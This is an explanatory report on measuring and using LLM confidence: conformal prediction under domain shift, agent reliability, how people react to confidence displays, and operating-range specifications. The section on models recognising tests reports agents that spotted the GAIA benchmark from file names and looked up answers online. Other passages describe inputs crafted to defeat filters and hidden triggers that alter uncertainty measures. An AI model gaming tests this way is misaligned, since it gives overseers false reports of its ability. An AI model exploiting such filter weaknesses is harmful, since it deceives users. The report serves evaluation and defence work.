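When the new questions differ from the old ones, an analyst can give more weight to the old graded cases that resemble the new questions. *Domain-Shift-Aware Conformal Prediction for Large Language Models* (Lin, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested this on 16 open-weight models and 17 exam subjects, calibrating on one subject and testing on another for all 272 ordered pairs. With ordinary conformal prediction and a 90% target, every model fell well short on some pairs, and several fell short on more than half of the pairs.

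Their method converts each question into a list of numbers that represents its meaning and trains a classifier to tell old questions from new ones. The weight of an old case is

w = P(new) / P(old) × (number of old questions / number of new questions)

If the two collections are equally large and the classifier gives an old case a 75% chance of being new, its weight is 3. The weighted cases then determine the threshold. Median coverage rose for all 16 models, and the answer sets grew modestly.

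The method needs a batch of new questions but no graded answers to them. It also assumes that the relation between a question and its right answer has stayed the same, which can't be checked from the questions alone. After an election, people may ask who the prime minister is in the same words as before. The classifier would find no difference, and every weight would be close to 1, even though the old answer had become wrong. Lin and colleagues prove a lower bound on coverage that allows for such changes, but calculating the loss in coverage would require graded answers to the new questions.

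Reweighting also uses up data. Suppose 10 of 100 graded cases resemble the new questions and get a weight of 9.1, while the other 90 get 0.1. The effective number of cases is

(Σw)² / Σw² = 100² / 829 ≈ 12

A threshold based on so few cases is imprecise. Lin and colleagues' method becomes more cautious when this happens, so it returns larger sets.

Grading some of the new cases avoids the assumption about unchanged answers. In the transfer from MMLU-Pro to science questions, *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models* found that reweighting the old cases let Llama-3.1-8B answer 38% of the questions. Setting the threshold on 100 newly graded science questions let it answer 56%, and using 500 raised this to 70%. With 25 graded questions it could answer none, because showing an error rate below 10% with 95% confidence takes at least 29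 cases without an error.

Online methods keep adjusting the threshold as results arrive. In adaptive conformal inference, which Isaac Gibbs and Emmanuel Candès introduced in 2021, the system has a target error rate α and a working rate αₜ, which it updates after each case:

αₜ₊₁ = αₜ + γ × (α − errorₜ)

Here errorₜ is 1 if the output failed and 0 if it didn't, and γ sets the size of the adjustment. With α = 0.1 and γ = 0.01, an error lowers the working rate by 0.009, which makes the next output more cautious, and a success raises it by 0.001. These changes balance only when one case in ten is an error, so the long-run average approaches 10% however the questions change. With these settings, the guarantee limits the deviation from the target to about 9 percentage points after 1,000 cases and about 1 point after 10,000, and errors can still cluster. The method also needs a grade for every case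 soon after the answer. A sales forecast can be checked against the sales figures when they arrive, but someone has to read a legal summary to grade it.

An operator can detect a change in the mix of questions from the inputs alone, by testing whether a classifier can tell old questions from new ones. The operator needs graded outputs to measure how that change affects the error rate, or to detect a change in the correct answers.

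### Different wording and other languages

In *Calibration Is Not Enough*, Xia, Ulmer and colleagues (2026) tested whether confidence figures stay stable when the instruction is reworded. They applied ten methods to 11 language models, with 1,000 test questions from each of four general-knowledge and science sets. They kept each question the same but worded the instruction around it in ten ways, such as "answer the question" and "provide an answer to the question". The robustness score is 1 minus the average standard deviation of the confidence figures across the wordings that produced equivalent answers.

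They also drew ten answers per question at temperature 0.7 and compared the confidence attached to each. The sensitivity score measures how much more confidence differs between answers with different meanings than between answers with the same meaning. It should be high, because two contradictory answers can't both be right. The table gives averages across the models on PopQA, one of the general-knowledge sets.

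| Method | ECE | AUROC | Robustness | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | 0.61 | 0.66 | 0.98 | 0.07 |
| Sequence probability | 0.39 | 0.84 | 0.95 | 0.20 |
| P(true) | 0.33 | 0.80 | 0.93 | 0.25 |
| Probe that reads the question only | 0.08 | 0.82 | 0.97 | 0.00 |
| Probe that reads the answer | 0.14 | 0.88 | 0.92 | 0.10 |

Rewording changed the confidence figures little. On PopQA and the science set SciQ, the robustness of all ten methods was between 0.89 and 0.99, so the figures typically varied by 1 to 11 percentage points. The low sensitivity is a bigger problem. A probe that sees only the question must give every answer to that question the same figure, yet on PopQA it had one of the lowest calibration errors and good discrimination, which it can achieve by recognising hard questions. If a new version of the model gave worse answers to the same questions, this kind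 of confidence figure might not change.

The robustness scores leave out wordings that changed the answer, so they don't show that accuracy is stable. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) tested accuracy directly by giving AI agents five rewordings of every task. These agents carry out tasks in several steps with tools such as a web browser. The 15 agents kept between 76% and 96% of their original accuracy, according to Princeton University's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*. The agent with the best overall reliability had an accuracy of 75% and kept 84% of it, which implies about 63% on the reworded tasks.

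Xia and colleagues used only English questions and left out methods that compare repeated answers. Their results don't show how confidence figures behave in other languages, and a threshold calibrated on English cases carries no guarantee for Portuguese ones. Software can easily detect an input's language. It can also check, without grading, how sensitive the system is to wording by asking it the same question in several forms and comparing the answers. Measuring the error rate for the new wording or language still requires graded answers.

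### A new model, setting, source or tool

A supplier can change the model behind a service while the questions stay the same. Lingjiao Chen, Matei Zaharia and James Zou found that GPT-4's accuracy at telling prime numbers from composite ones fell from 84% in the March 2023 version to 51% in the June version, while GPT-3.5 improved on the same task. A customer who had tested the March version would have had no reason to expect the fall, because the questions had not changed.

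A conformal threshold can fail in the same way, because it depends on how one model's scores relate to its errors. *Is Conformal Factuality for RAG-based LLMs Robust?* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) calibrated a claim filter on GPT-4 text and applied it to text from the small model Qwen3-4B. The share of filtered answers without a false claim could fall below the target, especially at strict targets and most clearly in mathematics. Some scoring methods stayed on target but deleted many more true claims, and they behaved differently again with two other models. GPT-4 and Qwen3-4B are very different models, so a minor update to a single model might have a smaller effect.

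The error rate of a system that searches documents before answering also depends on what it finds. When Chen and colleagues gave Qwen models of several sizes the right reference text for each question, the models' answers contained enough correct information more often than without it. The difference was large for biographies and general-knowledge questions. If the search tool stops finding the right document, the system relies on what the model learned in training, and its error rate moves towards that of the model without search.

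Changes to tools have had smaller effects on average. Rabanser and colleagues renamed data fields and changed date formats, and the agents kept 82% to 100% of their accuracy. When one in five tool calls failed at random, the agents kept 81% to 100%. But a small average drop can include complete failure on one type of task. While checking their own software, the Princeton researchers found that the agent failed every task with an Excel spreadsheet because one component was missing. If such tasks made up 5% of all tasks, overall accuracy would fall by at most 5 points.

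An operator can't detect any of these changes by watching the inputs, but can test the system at intervals on a fixed set of questions with known answers. With 200 questions per test, a fall in accuracy from 80% to 70% would be 2.3 standard errors, which would usually stand out. A fall to 76% would be less than one standard error and would look like chance. Changes in settings, such as the temperature, call for the same check.

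### Tasks with many steps

If each step of a task succeeds 99% of the time and failures are independent, the chance that all 20 steps of a 20-step task succeed is 0.99²⁰, or about 82%. Failures in real tasks are rarely independent, because one cause can make several steps fail. For example, an agent that misreads a request may carry the mistake through every later step.

If step failures are not independent, an agent with a 99% success rate per step could complete anywhere from 80% to 99% of tasks. It completes 99% if it gets every step wrong on 1% of tasks and makes no errors on the rest, and 80% if no task contains more than one failure. Clustered failures therefore raise the completion rate in this calculation, and 82% is close to the worst case.

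The larger risk is that the 99% success rate doesn't hold for later steps. Testers may have measured it on clean inputs, but at a late step the agent works from a long record of earlier actions that can include small mistakes. If success falls to 97% for the last ten steps, the chance of completing all 20 is about 67%. An agent can also notice and correct a mistake, which raises its chance of completing the task. For these reasons, testers need to run whole tasks to measure how often they fail.

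Rabanser and colleagues did this with 15 models on two benchmarks. GAIA has 165 research tasks that involve web browsing and files, and τ-bench simulates customer service for an airline. Each agent attempted each task five times, at temperature 0 where the model allowed it. The twelve metrics cover consistency, robustness, predictability and safety. For a task with a success rate of p across the five runs, outcome consistency is

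consistency = (2p − 1)²

The consistency score is 1 if the agent always succeeds or always fails at a task, and 0 if it succeeds half the time. Two agents with 70% accuracy can have very different consistency. An agent that always solves the same 70% of tasks has a consistency of 1, and an operator can learn which tasks not to give it. An agent with a 70% chance of solving each task succeeds five times in a row on only 17% of them.

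The 15 agents scored between 0.55 and 0.87 on outcome consistency. These scores are somewhat inflated, because an agent that succeeded by coin flip would still average about 0.2 over five runs. The first version of the study understated consistency because an error in its formula gave every task with mixed results a score of 0. The Princeton team corrected the error after four readers pointed it out.

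The agents also rated their confidence from 0 to 100 after each task. Their ECE ranged from 0.64 down to 0.07 and improved clearly in recent models, especially Claude models. Discrimination improved much less, with AUROC values between 0.54 and 0.75. The most accurate agent completed 80% of tasks but had an AUROC of 0.54, so its confidence was almost no help in choosing which results to check. On GAIA, discrimination has not improved noticeably over 24 months of model releases and is worse in some of the newest models.

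Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) used an earlier version of the study, with 14 models, and concluded that most agents can't tell which tasks they will get right. The final version is more favourable for τ-bench, where discrimination has generally improved. The final version's AUROC formula gives no credit for ties, so it may understate discrimination. Of the 50 original airline tasks in τ-bench, 24 had faults such as wrong answer keys, and dropping them improved the calibration of nearly all agents. Only 26 tasks remained, so small differences between agents on τ-bench mean little.

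Repeating a task reveals inconsistency without any grading, but it misses consistent mistakes, so the error rate can come only from graded results.

### Inputs chosen to get past a threshold

Every guarantee based on past cases assumes that nobody chose the new cases to defeat it. Suppose one false answer in 1,000 scores high enough to pass a filter. Someone who tries 1,000 wordings, each with that chance of getting a false answer through, has a 63% chance of finding at least one that works, and can then reuse it. The error rate on those repeated cases is 100%, however low it was on the calibration data. The calibration cases came from ordinary use and the new ones from a search for failures, so the two sets are no longer exchangeable.

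Confidence figures offer weak protection if a model can assign high confidence to false text supplied by someone else, as Claude Sonnet 4 did in the HaluEval test. Chen and colleagues tested a related weakness in conformal filters. They used a language model to replace true claims with plausible false ones, and kept only the replacements that the model rated as text it might have written. As the share of these false claims rose from zero to half, the share of filtered answers with no false claims fell sharply, to below the target.

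They then planted false claims in the calibration cases as well. When 25% of the test material but only 10% of the calibration material contained false claims, the filter fell far below its target. Including a large enough share in calibration brought the filter back to its target, but it then deleted everything from many more answers. This repair works only if the operator knows roughly how much manipulation to expect, and an attacker can change methods after seeing the threshold in use.

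Crude manipulation may be visible in the inputs, for example as strange strings of characters. A fluent false statement in a retrieved document looks like any other sentence, so detecting it depends on grading outputs. Grading a sample of outputs can still miss rare attacks. If one case in 1,000 is an attack, a random sample of 300 cases has a 26% chance of containing at least one.

### Models that recognise a test

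An error rate measured in a test may not hold in use if the model behaves differently when it recognises the test. The Princeton team found that its agents could tell they were working on a known test because file names in the setup contained the name of the GAIA benchmark. Agents often went straight to a website that hosted the answers. The team removed the name from the files and blocked common answer sites. Looking up answers raises an agent's test score but doesn't make it better at a customer's own tasks, which have no answer key online. To expose the difference, someone has to grade answers from real use or build test cases that the model can't distinguish from real use. Monitoring the inputs in use or grading more answers from the same test would not expose it.

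## How people respond to a confidence figure

Even a perfectly calibrated confidence figure improves a decision only if the person who receives it notices it, interprets it correctly and has a better option than accepting the answer. In experiments, some displays of confidence have helped people, while others have changed their behaviour without making their decisions more accurate. Chatbots usually give no figure, so people judge their confidence from other cues, several of which have little to do with accuracy.

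### What people infer when they see no figure

*What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) compared models' internal confidence with readers' confidence in the same answers. In the first experiment, 122 people read questions along with a model's answer and explanation, and estimated the probability that the answer was correct. GPT-3.5 and PaLM 2 had answered multiple-choice exam questions, and GPT-4o mini trivia questions. The models' confidence, computed from token probabilities, distinguished correct from incorrect answers with an AUROC of 0.75 to 0.78. The readers' estimates had an AUROC of about 0.6, slightly better than guessing, so the explanations conveyed little of the information in the models' probabilities.

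Readers also overestimated the models' accuracy, perhaps partly because of the choice of questions. The researchers spread them across levels of model confidence, so the models got only 50% to 63% right, and a reader who expected a chatbot's usual accuracy would have guessed too high. This selection doesn't explain the low AUROC as easily.

A second experiment, with 179 people, varied the length of the explanations. Readers trusted long explanations more than short ones, and short ones more than an answer with only a phrase such as "I am somewhat sure". But long explanations did not help readers tell right answers from wrong ones. The readers' AUROC on this task was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with none.

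People also judge confidence by speed. *Beliefs about accuracy shape confidence attributions to humans and artificial agents* (Colombatto and Fleming, 2026) reports seven preregistered experiments with 52 to 113 participants each. In the first, participants watched another person and a robot choose which of two noisy images contained a faint pattern, and rated how confident each seemed on a scale from 0 to 100. They rated faster choices as more confident. This is reasonable with people, but a chatbot's speed also depends on the size of the model and how busy the server is.

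Participants rated the robot's confidence at 54 and the person's at 46, although the same rules generated both agents' choices and response times. The difference remained when only the label changed, to "computer algorithm", and when the task was to compare countries' populations. It disappeared overall when the agents judged emotions from faces. Beliefs about ability explain at least part of the difference. After watching one algorithm choose correctly 79% of the time and another 54%, participants rated the first as more confident (59 against 55) even when the two later performed equally well. In an advice-taking test, people changed their choices more often when an algorithm disagreed with them than when a person did. These agents only made simple choices, so the experiments don't show how large the effect would be with a chatbot that writes explanations.

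### Wrong advice and the willingness to say "I don't know"

Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, tested whether people still decline to answer when they are unsure if AI advice is available. In five experiments, 3,132 people were asked six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of a team's uniform, and could always decline to answer. In the first experiment, people without AI withheld 36% of their answers, while those who could consult a language model withheld 6%. In a repeat with pre-recorded wrong advice, people without the advice withheld 44% and those with it withheld 3%.

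The researchers chose questions that the model, Step 3.5 Flash, nearly always got wrong, so the results don't measure how often AI misleads people in everyday use. Several newer models answered most of the questions correctly much of the time. The study shows what people do when the advice is bad, but it didn't test whether they would stop withholding answers to the same extent with a mostly reliable system.

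In the next three experiments, some participants also earned 10 cents for each correct answer and lost 10 cents for each wrong one.

| Experiment | Payment | Withheld, without AI → with AI | Correct, without AI → with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Study 2: participants also rate their confidence | No | 17% → 1% | 28% → 10% |
| | Yes | 21% → 2% | 33% → 17% |
| Study 3: reminder of the payment at every question | No | 32% → 2% | 28% → 11% |
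| | Yes | 41% → 8% | 27% → 16% |
| Study 4: AI advice appears without a request | No | 35% → 1% | 27% → 7% |
| | Yes | 39% → 7% | 27% → 14% |

People with AI answered more questions but got fewer right, so some must have abandoned answers that would have been right. They were also more confident. In Study 2, average confidence without payment was 76 out of 100 for people with AI and 30 for those without it.

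Payment made people consult the AI less and improved their accuracy when it was available, but it restored little of their willingness to withhold an answer. Under the payment rule, answering was worthwhile only if the chance of being right was better than even. At the rates in Study 3, the average participant would have lost about 3 cents over the six questions without AI and 36 cents with it. The stakes were small, and larger ones might have had more effect. The AI showed no confidence figure, so the experiments did not test whether a low figure would have made people more cautious.

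### Numbers, labels, phrases and highlighting

People respond to expressions of doubt. *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) measured how often people relied on an answer after different introductory phrases. They relied on the answer 4% of the time after "I'm not sure, maybe it's" and 96% after "I am certain it's". But phrases with similar meanings had different effects. People relied on the answer 52% of the time after "I'm pretty sure it's", 68% after "I'm fairly sure it's" and 84% after "I'm pretty confident it's". All the reported percentages are multiples of four, which suggests about 25 judgements per phrase, so the smaller differences may be due to chance. The study did not measure whether people made better decisions.

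In their second experiment, Steyvers and colleagues gave participants explanations that described the model as "not sure", "somewhat sure" or "sure", regardless of its internal confidence. When the researchers kept only the cases in which the wording happened to match that confidence, participants' estimates were better calibrated and discriminated better between right and wrong answers. On the exam questions, participants also chose an answer themselves, and in the matching cases their choices were no more accurate.

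Knowing that an answer is doubtful doesn't reveal the right one. If a model's answer to a question with four options has a 40% chance of being correct, the other three have an average chance of 20%. A reader with no knowledge of the subject should therefore keep the model's answer, even after correctly judging that it is probably wrong. An accurate confidence figure would be more useful if the reader could decline to answer or look the question up.

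*Too Sure for Our Own Good*, a study by Fregosi, Vicente and colleagues, found that people's accuracy rose more after AI advice when the confidence labels matched whether the advice was right. The 184 participants answered each of 20 logic puzzles alone, then saw advice from a simulated AI, labelled as high, medium or low confidence, and could change their answer. The advice was right on half of the puzzles. On the eight puzzles where right advice was labelled high confidence or wrong advice was labelled low confidence, accuracy rose by 20 percentage points. On the seven where these labels were reversed, it rose by only 2 points. Participants tended to accept wrong advice labelled high confidence and reject right advice labelled low confidence.

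The study calls the first kind of label "calibrated", but these labels also discriminate perfectly, because they are high for every right answer and low for every wrong one. No method tested on language models has come close to that in general use, so a real confidence figure is likely to deliver less than the 20 points. The 20 points also include the benefit of the advice itself, because nobody saw the advice without a label. Everyone saw the same puzzles with the same labels, so differences between the puzzles may account for part of the result.

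Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026), in *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, gave 192 people eight difficult medical questions with answers from GPT-4o mini, half of which were wrong. One group saw the answers with no uncertainty information. The other three groups saw the same answers with one score for the whole answer, a score for each reasoning step, or shading on the words the model had given a low probability. Participants could search the web and open links to check the answers.

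| Display | Study | Change in behaviour | Effect on decision accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| High, medium or low label | Fregosi and colleagues | People followed high-confidence advice and resisted low-confidence advice | +20 points with fitting labels, +2 with reversed ones |
| Wording matched to model confidence | Steyvers and colleagues | Better at telling right answers from wrong ones | No improvement |
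| One score for the whole answer | Villavicencio and colleagues | Less confident in their own answers | No reliable gain |
| A score for each reasoning step | Villavicencio and colleagues | Less confident in their own answers, and fewer outside checks | No reliable gain |
| Shading on doubtful words | Villavicencio and colleagues | Agreed with the AI more often | No reliable gain |

More detail did not make people more careful. The drop in outside checks is the most worrying result, because the model that wrote the answers also produced the scores. The comparison can't show which format is best, because the methods of estimating uncertainty also differed. The whole-answer and step scores were the model's own statements, while the shading came from token probabilities. A better estimate in the same format might have worked better.

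Highlighting had a more favourable result in *To Rely or Not to Rely?* (2024), which tested it on law-school entrance questions and numerical estimates. Both highlighting and a written disclaimer made people less likely to adopt all or nearly all of the AI's advice. But the results differed between the two tasks and, according to the study, a display that works on one task may not work on another.

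People interpret numbers differently, just as they do words. Fregosi and colleagues chose labels partly because 75% had counted as high confidence in one earlier study and medium in another. In long answers, the reader also has to decide which marked passages matter for the task and what to do about them. *U-Lens* (2026) tries to address this problem with an interface for finding and assessing uncertain parts.

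### When a calibrated figure conflicts with the user's own judgement

Someone with relevant knowledge can draw on both the AI's confidence and their own. *Human-Aligned Calibration for AI-Assisted Decision Making* (2023) shows that even a fully rational person can find it hard to combine a calibrated figure with their own judgement.

Suppose an AI gives a 70% chance of a fracture to 100 X-rays and a 60% chance to another 100, and is calibrated on both groups. A radiologist suspects a fracture in half of each group. The actual share of fractures is as follows:

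| AI's figure | Radiologist suspects a fracture | Radiologist does not | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 50% | 90% | 70% |
| 60% | 80% | 40% | 60% |

When the radiologist suspects a fracture, the AI's lower figure should worry her more than its higher one. She is unlikely to discover this rule, because it contradicts the ordinary meaning of the numbers. The paper proves that the problem disappears if the AI's figures are aligned with the person's confidence, so that trusting higher figures more is always part of a best policy. One way to do this is to calibrate the AI separately for each level of the person's own confidence. In the example, it would then report 50%, 90%, 80% and 40%.

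*Human-Alignment Influences the Utility of AI-assisted Decision Making* (2025) tested the idea with a card game in which four groups of about 100 people saw AI confidence figures aligned to different degrees. *Learning to Decide with AI Assistance under Human-Alignment* (2026) proves that perfect alignment lets a decision-maker learn the best policy more efficiently. Its data from two studies of people showed that assuming perfect alignment could still help when the actual alignment was weaker.

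This approach needs a record of what the person thought before seeing the AI's figure. According to *As Confidence Aligns* (2025), people's self-confidence drifts towards the confidence an AI displays. This can correct overconfidence or underconfidence, but it can also make a well-calibrated person less calibrated. When the AI acted as a peer, people with worse-calibrated self-confidence tended to reach less accurate joint decisions (a correlation of −0.43 between their expected calibration error and accuracy), though this doesn't prove that poor calibration caused the errors.

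### What a human reviewer can add

A common safeguard is to send the answers with the lowest confidence to a person. If a share s of all cases goes to review, the model is right on a share a of those cases, and the reviewer's final decision is right on a share r, then

gain in overall accuracy = s × (r − a)

Suppose a system gives 1,000 answers, of which 100 are wrong, and sends the 200 least certain to a reviewer. If those 200 contain 50 of the errors, the system is right on 75% of them. A reviewer who is right on 85% of them raises overall accuracy from 90% to 92%. Even a perfect reviewer could raise it only to 95%, because the other 50 errors are never reviewed.

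People who see a model's answers can also end up less accurate than the model alone. In Steyvers and colleagues' experiments with exam questions, people who saw the models' answers were right 51% and 45% of the time, while the models alone were right 52% and 47% of the time. When people changed an answer, their choice was right 33% of the time, against 39% for the answer they had rejected. The participants were members of the public answering specialist questions, and a trained reviewer with access to the source documents should do better. But an institution can't safely choose reviewers by asking who knows the subject, because participants who rated their own knowledge highly were not clearly better at judging the models' answers.

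A reviewer who knows that every case in the queue has low confidence may reject too many of them. Fregosi and colleagues found that people often kept their own wrong answer when right advice had a low-confidence label. In the example, 150 of the 200 reviewed answers are right. A reviewer who corrects 30 of the 50 errors but overturns 30 right answers still ends up with 150 right answers.

It may also matter whether reviewers see the AI's answer before or after recording their own. Experiments by Marcoccia and colleagues suggest that reviewers who see it first will rarely say they don't know, which removes the chance to pass a difficult case to someone more expert. Recording their own answer first preserves an independent judgement but takes more time. Neither Marcoccia and colleagues nor Fregosi and colleagues compared the two orders, and participants in the Fregosi study still followed some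 confident wrong advice after answering on their own. Requiring reviewers to check a source is a more direct remedy, since the step scores in Villavicencio and colleagues' study led people to check less.

Reviewing low-confidence answers doesn't catch the errors a model makes with high confidence. In the example, 800 answers go straight to users without review, and 50 of them, or one in 16, are wrong. Users would have to find these errors themselves, and they are more likely to accept a wrong answer if the system labels it high-confidence.

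## What would count as a secure operating range

Neither a confidence figure nor human review reveals every error, so an institution has to decide in advance which questions a system may answer and how many wrong answers it will accept. A secure operating range states that decision in a testable form. Within the range, testers have shown that the system meets a stated error rate, the operator monitors that rate, and the system resists attempts to raise it. The system abstains from answering anything outside the range. No standards body defines the term, so the definition below is a working one. Most of its parts have counterparts in the rules for measuring instruments, vehicles and aircraft.

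### What the claim has to state

1. The task and the inputs admitted. "Answers medical questions" is too vague to test. The claim should name the users, languages, subjects and kinds of document, and list the questions that the system must refuse.
2. What counts as an error, how serious each kind is and who grades the answers. An error rate that mixes spelling mistakes with wrong doses can't guide a decision.
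3. The maximum error rate among answered cases and the statistical confidence with which tests have shown it. Abstentions don't count as correct answers.
4. The maximum error rate in the worst relevant subgroup, such as one type of question or one language.
5. The abstention rule. Dietterich (2024), in *Uncertainty Quantification in Machine Learning*, describes abstention as a way to guarantee high accuracy on the remaining predictions. A system that answers nothing would satisfy any error limit, so the claim also needs a minimum share of questions answered.
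6. The exact version of the model, its instructions and settings, its search tool and documents, and the threshold.
7. The conditions that end the claim, such as a new model version, a bad monitoring result or an expiry date.
8. Resistance to manipulation. The claim should say what an attacker can change, how many attempts the system allows and how often testers succeeded.

Resistance to manipulation is the hardest of these to express as a number because attackers change their methods. They may also target the confidence figure instead of the answer. DNV cites research in which hidden triggers planted in a model altered its uncertainty measures without affecting its main outputs, so a test that graded only the answers would miss the attack.

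### What instruments, vehicles and aircraft offer

Makers of measuring instruments have long tied accuracy to conditions of use. The international vocabulary of measurement, maintained by the Joint Committee for Guides in Metrology, defines a rated operating condition as one that must hold during a measurement for the instrument to perform as designed. OIML's *rated operating conditions* (2022), an entry in the vocabulary of the international body for legal metrology, links such conditions to a maximum permissible error. A laboratory balance, for example, might have an error of at most 0.01 grams for loads up to 200 grams at 10 to 30 °C. A language model's operating range would likewise need to state both the conditions of use and the error limit that holds under them, since neither means much without the other.

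Metrologists also distinguish conditions of use from test conditions. JCGM's *reference operating condition* is one prescribed for evaluating an instrument or comparing results, and some standards use the term for the condition in which uncertainty is smallest. A benchmark score is closer to a result under reference conditions, but a buyer needs the error rate under conditions of use, which are usually less controlled.

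The comparison fails when test results are generalized to untested cases. An engineer who checks the balance at 10, 20 and 30 °C can reasonably assume that it works at 25 °C, because temperature is a single number and its effect is usually gradual. Questions don't lie on a scale like this. Adding "on dialysis" to a question about a dose can change the right answer completely, and there is no series of intermediate questions that an engineer could test to find where the answer changes.

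Developers of automated vehicles call the conditions their systems can handle, such as types of road, speeds and weather, an operational design domain. *Key Concepts in AI Safety* (Rudner and Toner, 2024) gives the example of a car trained on roads in San Francisco that then encounters snow in Boston. An engineer who plans for Boston can add snow to the tests or exclude it from the domain. Stopping or handing over at the edge of the domain also suits language models, and is easier for them because a chatbot can usually decline a question safely, while a car can't simply stop on a motorway. But a vehicle's developers can list many of the relevant conditions in advance, and nobody can do that for everything a user might type.

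In aviation, *Data-centric Operational Design Domain Characterization for Machine Learning-based Aeronautical Products* (Kaakai, Adibhatla and colleagues, 2023) starts from the data a system may encounter instead of the driving scenarios common in road transport. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) divides the operating range into two levels in its 2024 guidance on machine learning. The operational domain covers the whole system, including conditions such as weather and geography. The operational design domain describes the inputs to the machine-learning part in more detail. Permitted ranges can depend on each other. For example, a system might accept high speeds only above a certain altitude.

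EASA's guidance comes closest to the working definition. Under it, developers should design the system to indicate confidence in its output. In operation, the system should check that its inputs stay inside the design domain, its outputs stay within performance limits and its confidence stays at the specified level. It should also make the results available for recording. The guidance covers only models frozen at approval. A customer of a commercial chatbot can meet this condition only if the supplier keeps one version available and unchanged.

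EASA also lists what a developer must do again when reusing an approved component. For a new application, the developer must address nearly every objective again. Moving the component to different computing hardware requires no new training data, but the developer must verify the implementation again. The objectives on confidence, monitoring and recording apply after every kind of change listed. An institution could draw up a similar list for a language model, with different tests for a new prompt, a new set of documents and a new model. A new model would require redoing almost everything, although the old test questions might still be usable if they had stayed secret.

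However, aviation has no finished method to copy. EASA initially accepts no machine-learning components at the highest levels of criticality. Its 2024 paper names large language models as a future subject but doesn't cover them. In June, EASA (2026) proposed extending its guidance to reinforcement learning, symbolic AI and more autonomous systems. In a paper for a September conference of aviation authorities, EASA (2026) still listed language models among the emerging technologies for discussion. Even for conventional machine learning, Werner (2026) writes in *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* that the guidance gives developers limited help in defining the two domains. Ten parameters with five ranges each already give almost ten million combinations, and a typed question has no fixed list of parameters.

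### Deciding whether a question is inside the range

A thermometer can show whether a balance is within its rated temperatures, but checking whether a typed question is within a system's operating range requires a prediction that can itself be wrong. Rudner and Toner illustrate this difficulty with a program that reads handwritten digits. If a squashed insect covers the digit, the program still has to divide its probability among the ten digits. Adding a "none of the above" option doesn't solve the problem, because developers have no data that represent everything the option would need to cover. Rudner and Toner conclude that nobody can verify in advance that a system will estimate its uncertainty properly under novel conditions.

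A language model is more flexible than the digit reader because a developer can instruct it to refuse certain questions, such as those about children. But it may still miss some. "What can I give a patient who weighs 14 kilograms?" almost certainly concerns a child but doesn't contain the word "child". A filter for unusual wording would probably miss it too, because the wording is ordinary.

One response is to restrict the input so that ordinary software can check it. Users choose a subject from a menu and a name from a list, which is less convenient but makes it clear which questions are in range. The other response is to accept free text and measure how often the check fails. Suppose 100 of every 1,000 questions are out of range and the check misses five of them. If the system answers half of those five wrongly and has a 1% error rate on the 900 questions in range, it makes 9 + 2.5 = 11.5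 errors in 905 answers, a rate of 1.3%.

A test with only in-range questions would give an error rate of 1%. The test should therefore include out-of-range questions in the proportion that users send them, and the error limit should cover every question the system answers. Such a test measures how often the check fails on the kinds of question users already send, but not on kinds that nobody has sent yet.

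### When to hand a case to a person

The costs of errors and of review determine the threshold for abstention. Suppose a wrong answer costs L, a review costs h and the reviewer is always right. If an answer is correct with probability p, using it without review has an expected loss of (1 − p) × L. That is less than the cost of review when

(1 − p) × L < h, or p > 1 − h/L

With L = 1,000 and h = 20, the threshold is 0.98. At exactly 0.98, both options cost 20 on average. If review costs as much as an error, the threshold falls to zero and review is never worthwhile.

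The rule assumes that the confidence figure equals p. If answers marked 0.98 are right only 90% of the time, the expected loss is 100 for each one instead of 20, and the institution would have done better to review them all. The confidence figure therefore needs to be well calibrated near the threshold, which good average calibration over all confidence levels doesn't guarantee. Grading a hundred answers marked about 0.98 would usually reveal an error of this size, because about ten would be wrong instead of two.

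Discrimination also matters. If a system is right 95% of the time and gives every answer a confidence of 0.95, all its answers go to review at a cost of 20 each. Suppose a better confidence figure separates the same answers into 80% that are right 99% of the time and 20% that are right 79% of the time. The operator can then use the larger group without review, at an expected loss of 10 per answer, and review the rest. The average cost per answer falls to 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 20 = 12.

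An institution needs both a limit on the average error rate, to control total harm, and the cost rule, to decide individual cases. Suppose 900 answers each have a 0.5% chance of being wrong and another 100 each have a 15% chance. The average is 1.95%, which meets a 2% limit, but each of the 100 doubtful answers has an expected loss of 150 and would cost only 20 to review.

Real reviewers make mistakes, and if they get a share e of cases wrong, review costs h + eL and the threshold becomes 1 − h/L − e. With e = 0.03, the threshold falls from 0.98 to 0.95. Poor reviewers therefore justify more automatic answers, which is a reason to measure reviewers' error rates too. EASA's September paper makes the related point that simply placing a human "in the loop" is not enough.

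### A specification for a hospital pharmacy

A formulary is a hospital's list of approved medicines, with dose limits, interactions and storage rules. Suppose a hospital wants a language model to answer questions from ward staff using only this list. A wrong answer costs 1,000 euros on average, and a pharmacist's review costs 20 euros. All the figures in the specification are illustrative.

| Part of the claim | Specification |
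|---|---|
| Task and inputs | Typed English questions about an adult's maximum daily dose, an interaction between two medicines, or storage. Staff choose the question type from a menu. The formulary has 600 medicines. The system refuses questions about children, pregnancy, or kidney or liver disease |
| Errors | Serious: a wrong dose limit, a missed or invented interaction, or storage advice that would spoil a medicine. Minor: any other mistake. Two pharmacists grade each answer separately and a third settles disagreements |
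| Error limit | Serious errors in fewer than 1% of answered questions, shown with 95% confidence |
| Worst subgroup | Serious errors in fewer than 2% of answers for each question type, shown with 95% confidence |
| Abstention | The duty pharmacist receives every question that names an unlisted medicine, mentions an excluded condition or has a confidence below 0.98. The system answers at least 70% of the questions inside its range |
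| Version | One named model version, one prompt, one temperature, one search program, one formulary edition and one method of computing confidence |
| End of the claim | Any change to those components, three serious errors in a month's sample of 200 graded answers, or the passing of 12 months |
| Manipulation | Users can change only the wording of a question, and the system reads no document except the formulary. After five rewordings, the question goes to the pharmacist. Testers try to obtain false answers under the same rules, and the claim reports how often they succeed |

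If the three question types are about equally common, 945 answered test questions, 315 of each type, could support both limits, provided the system makes at most four serious errors overall and at most two on any type. The pharmacists would need to start with more than 945 questions, because the system will hand some over unanswered. They should take the questions from the ward's real enquiries, including those outside the range.

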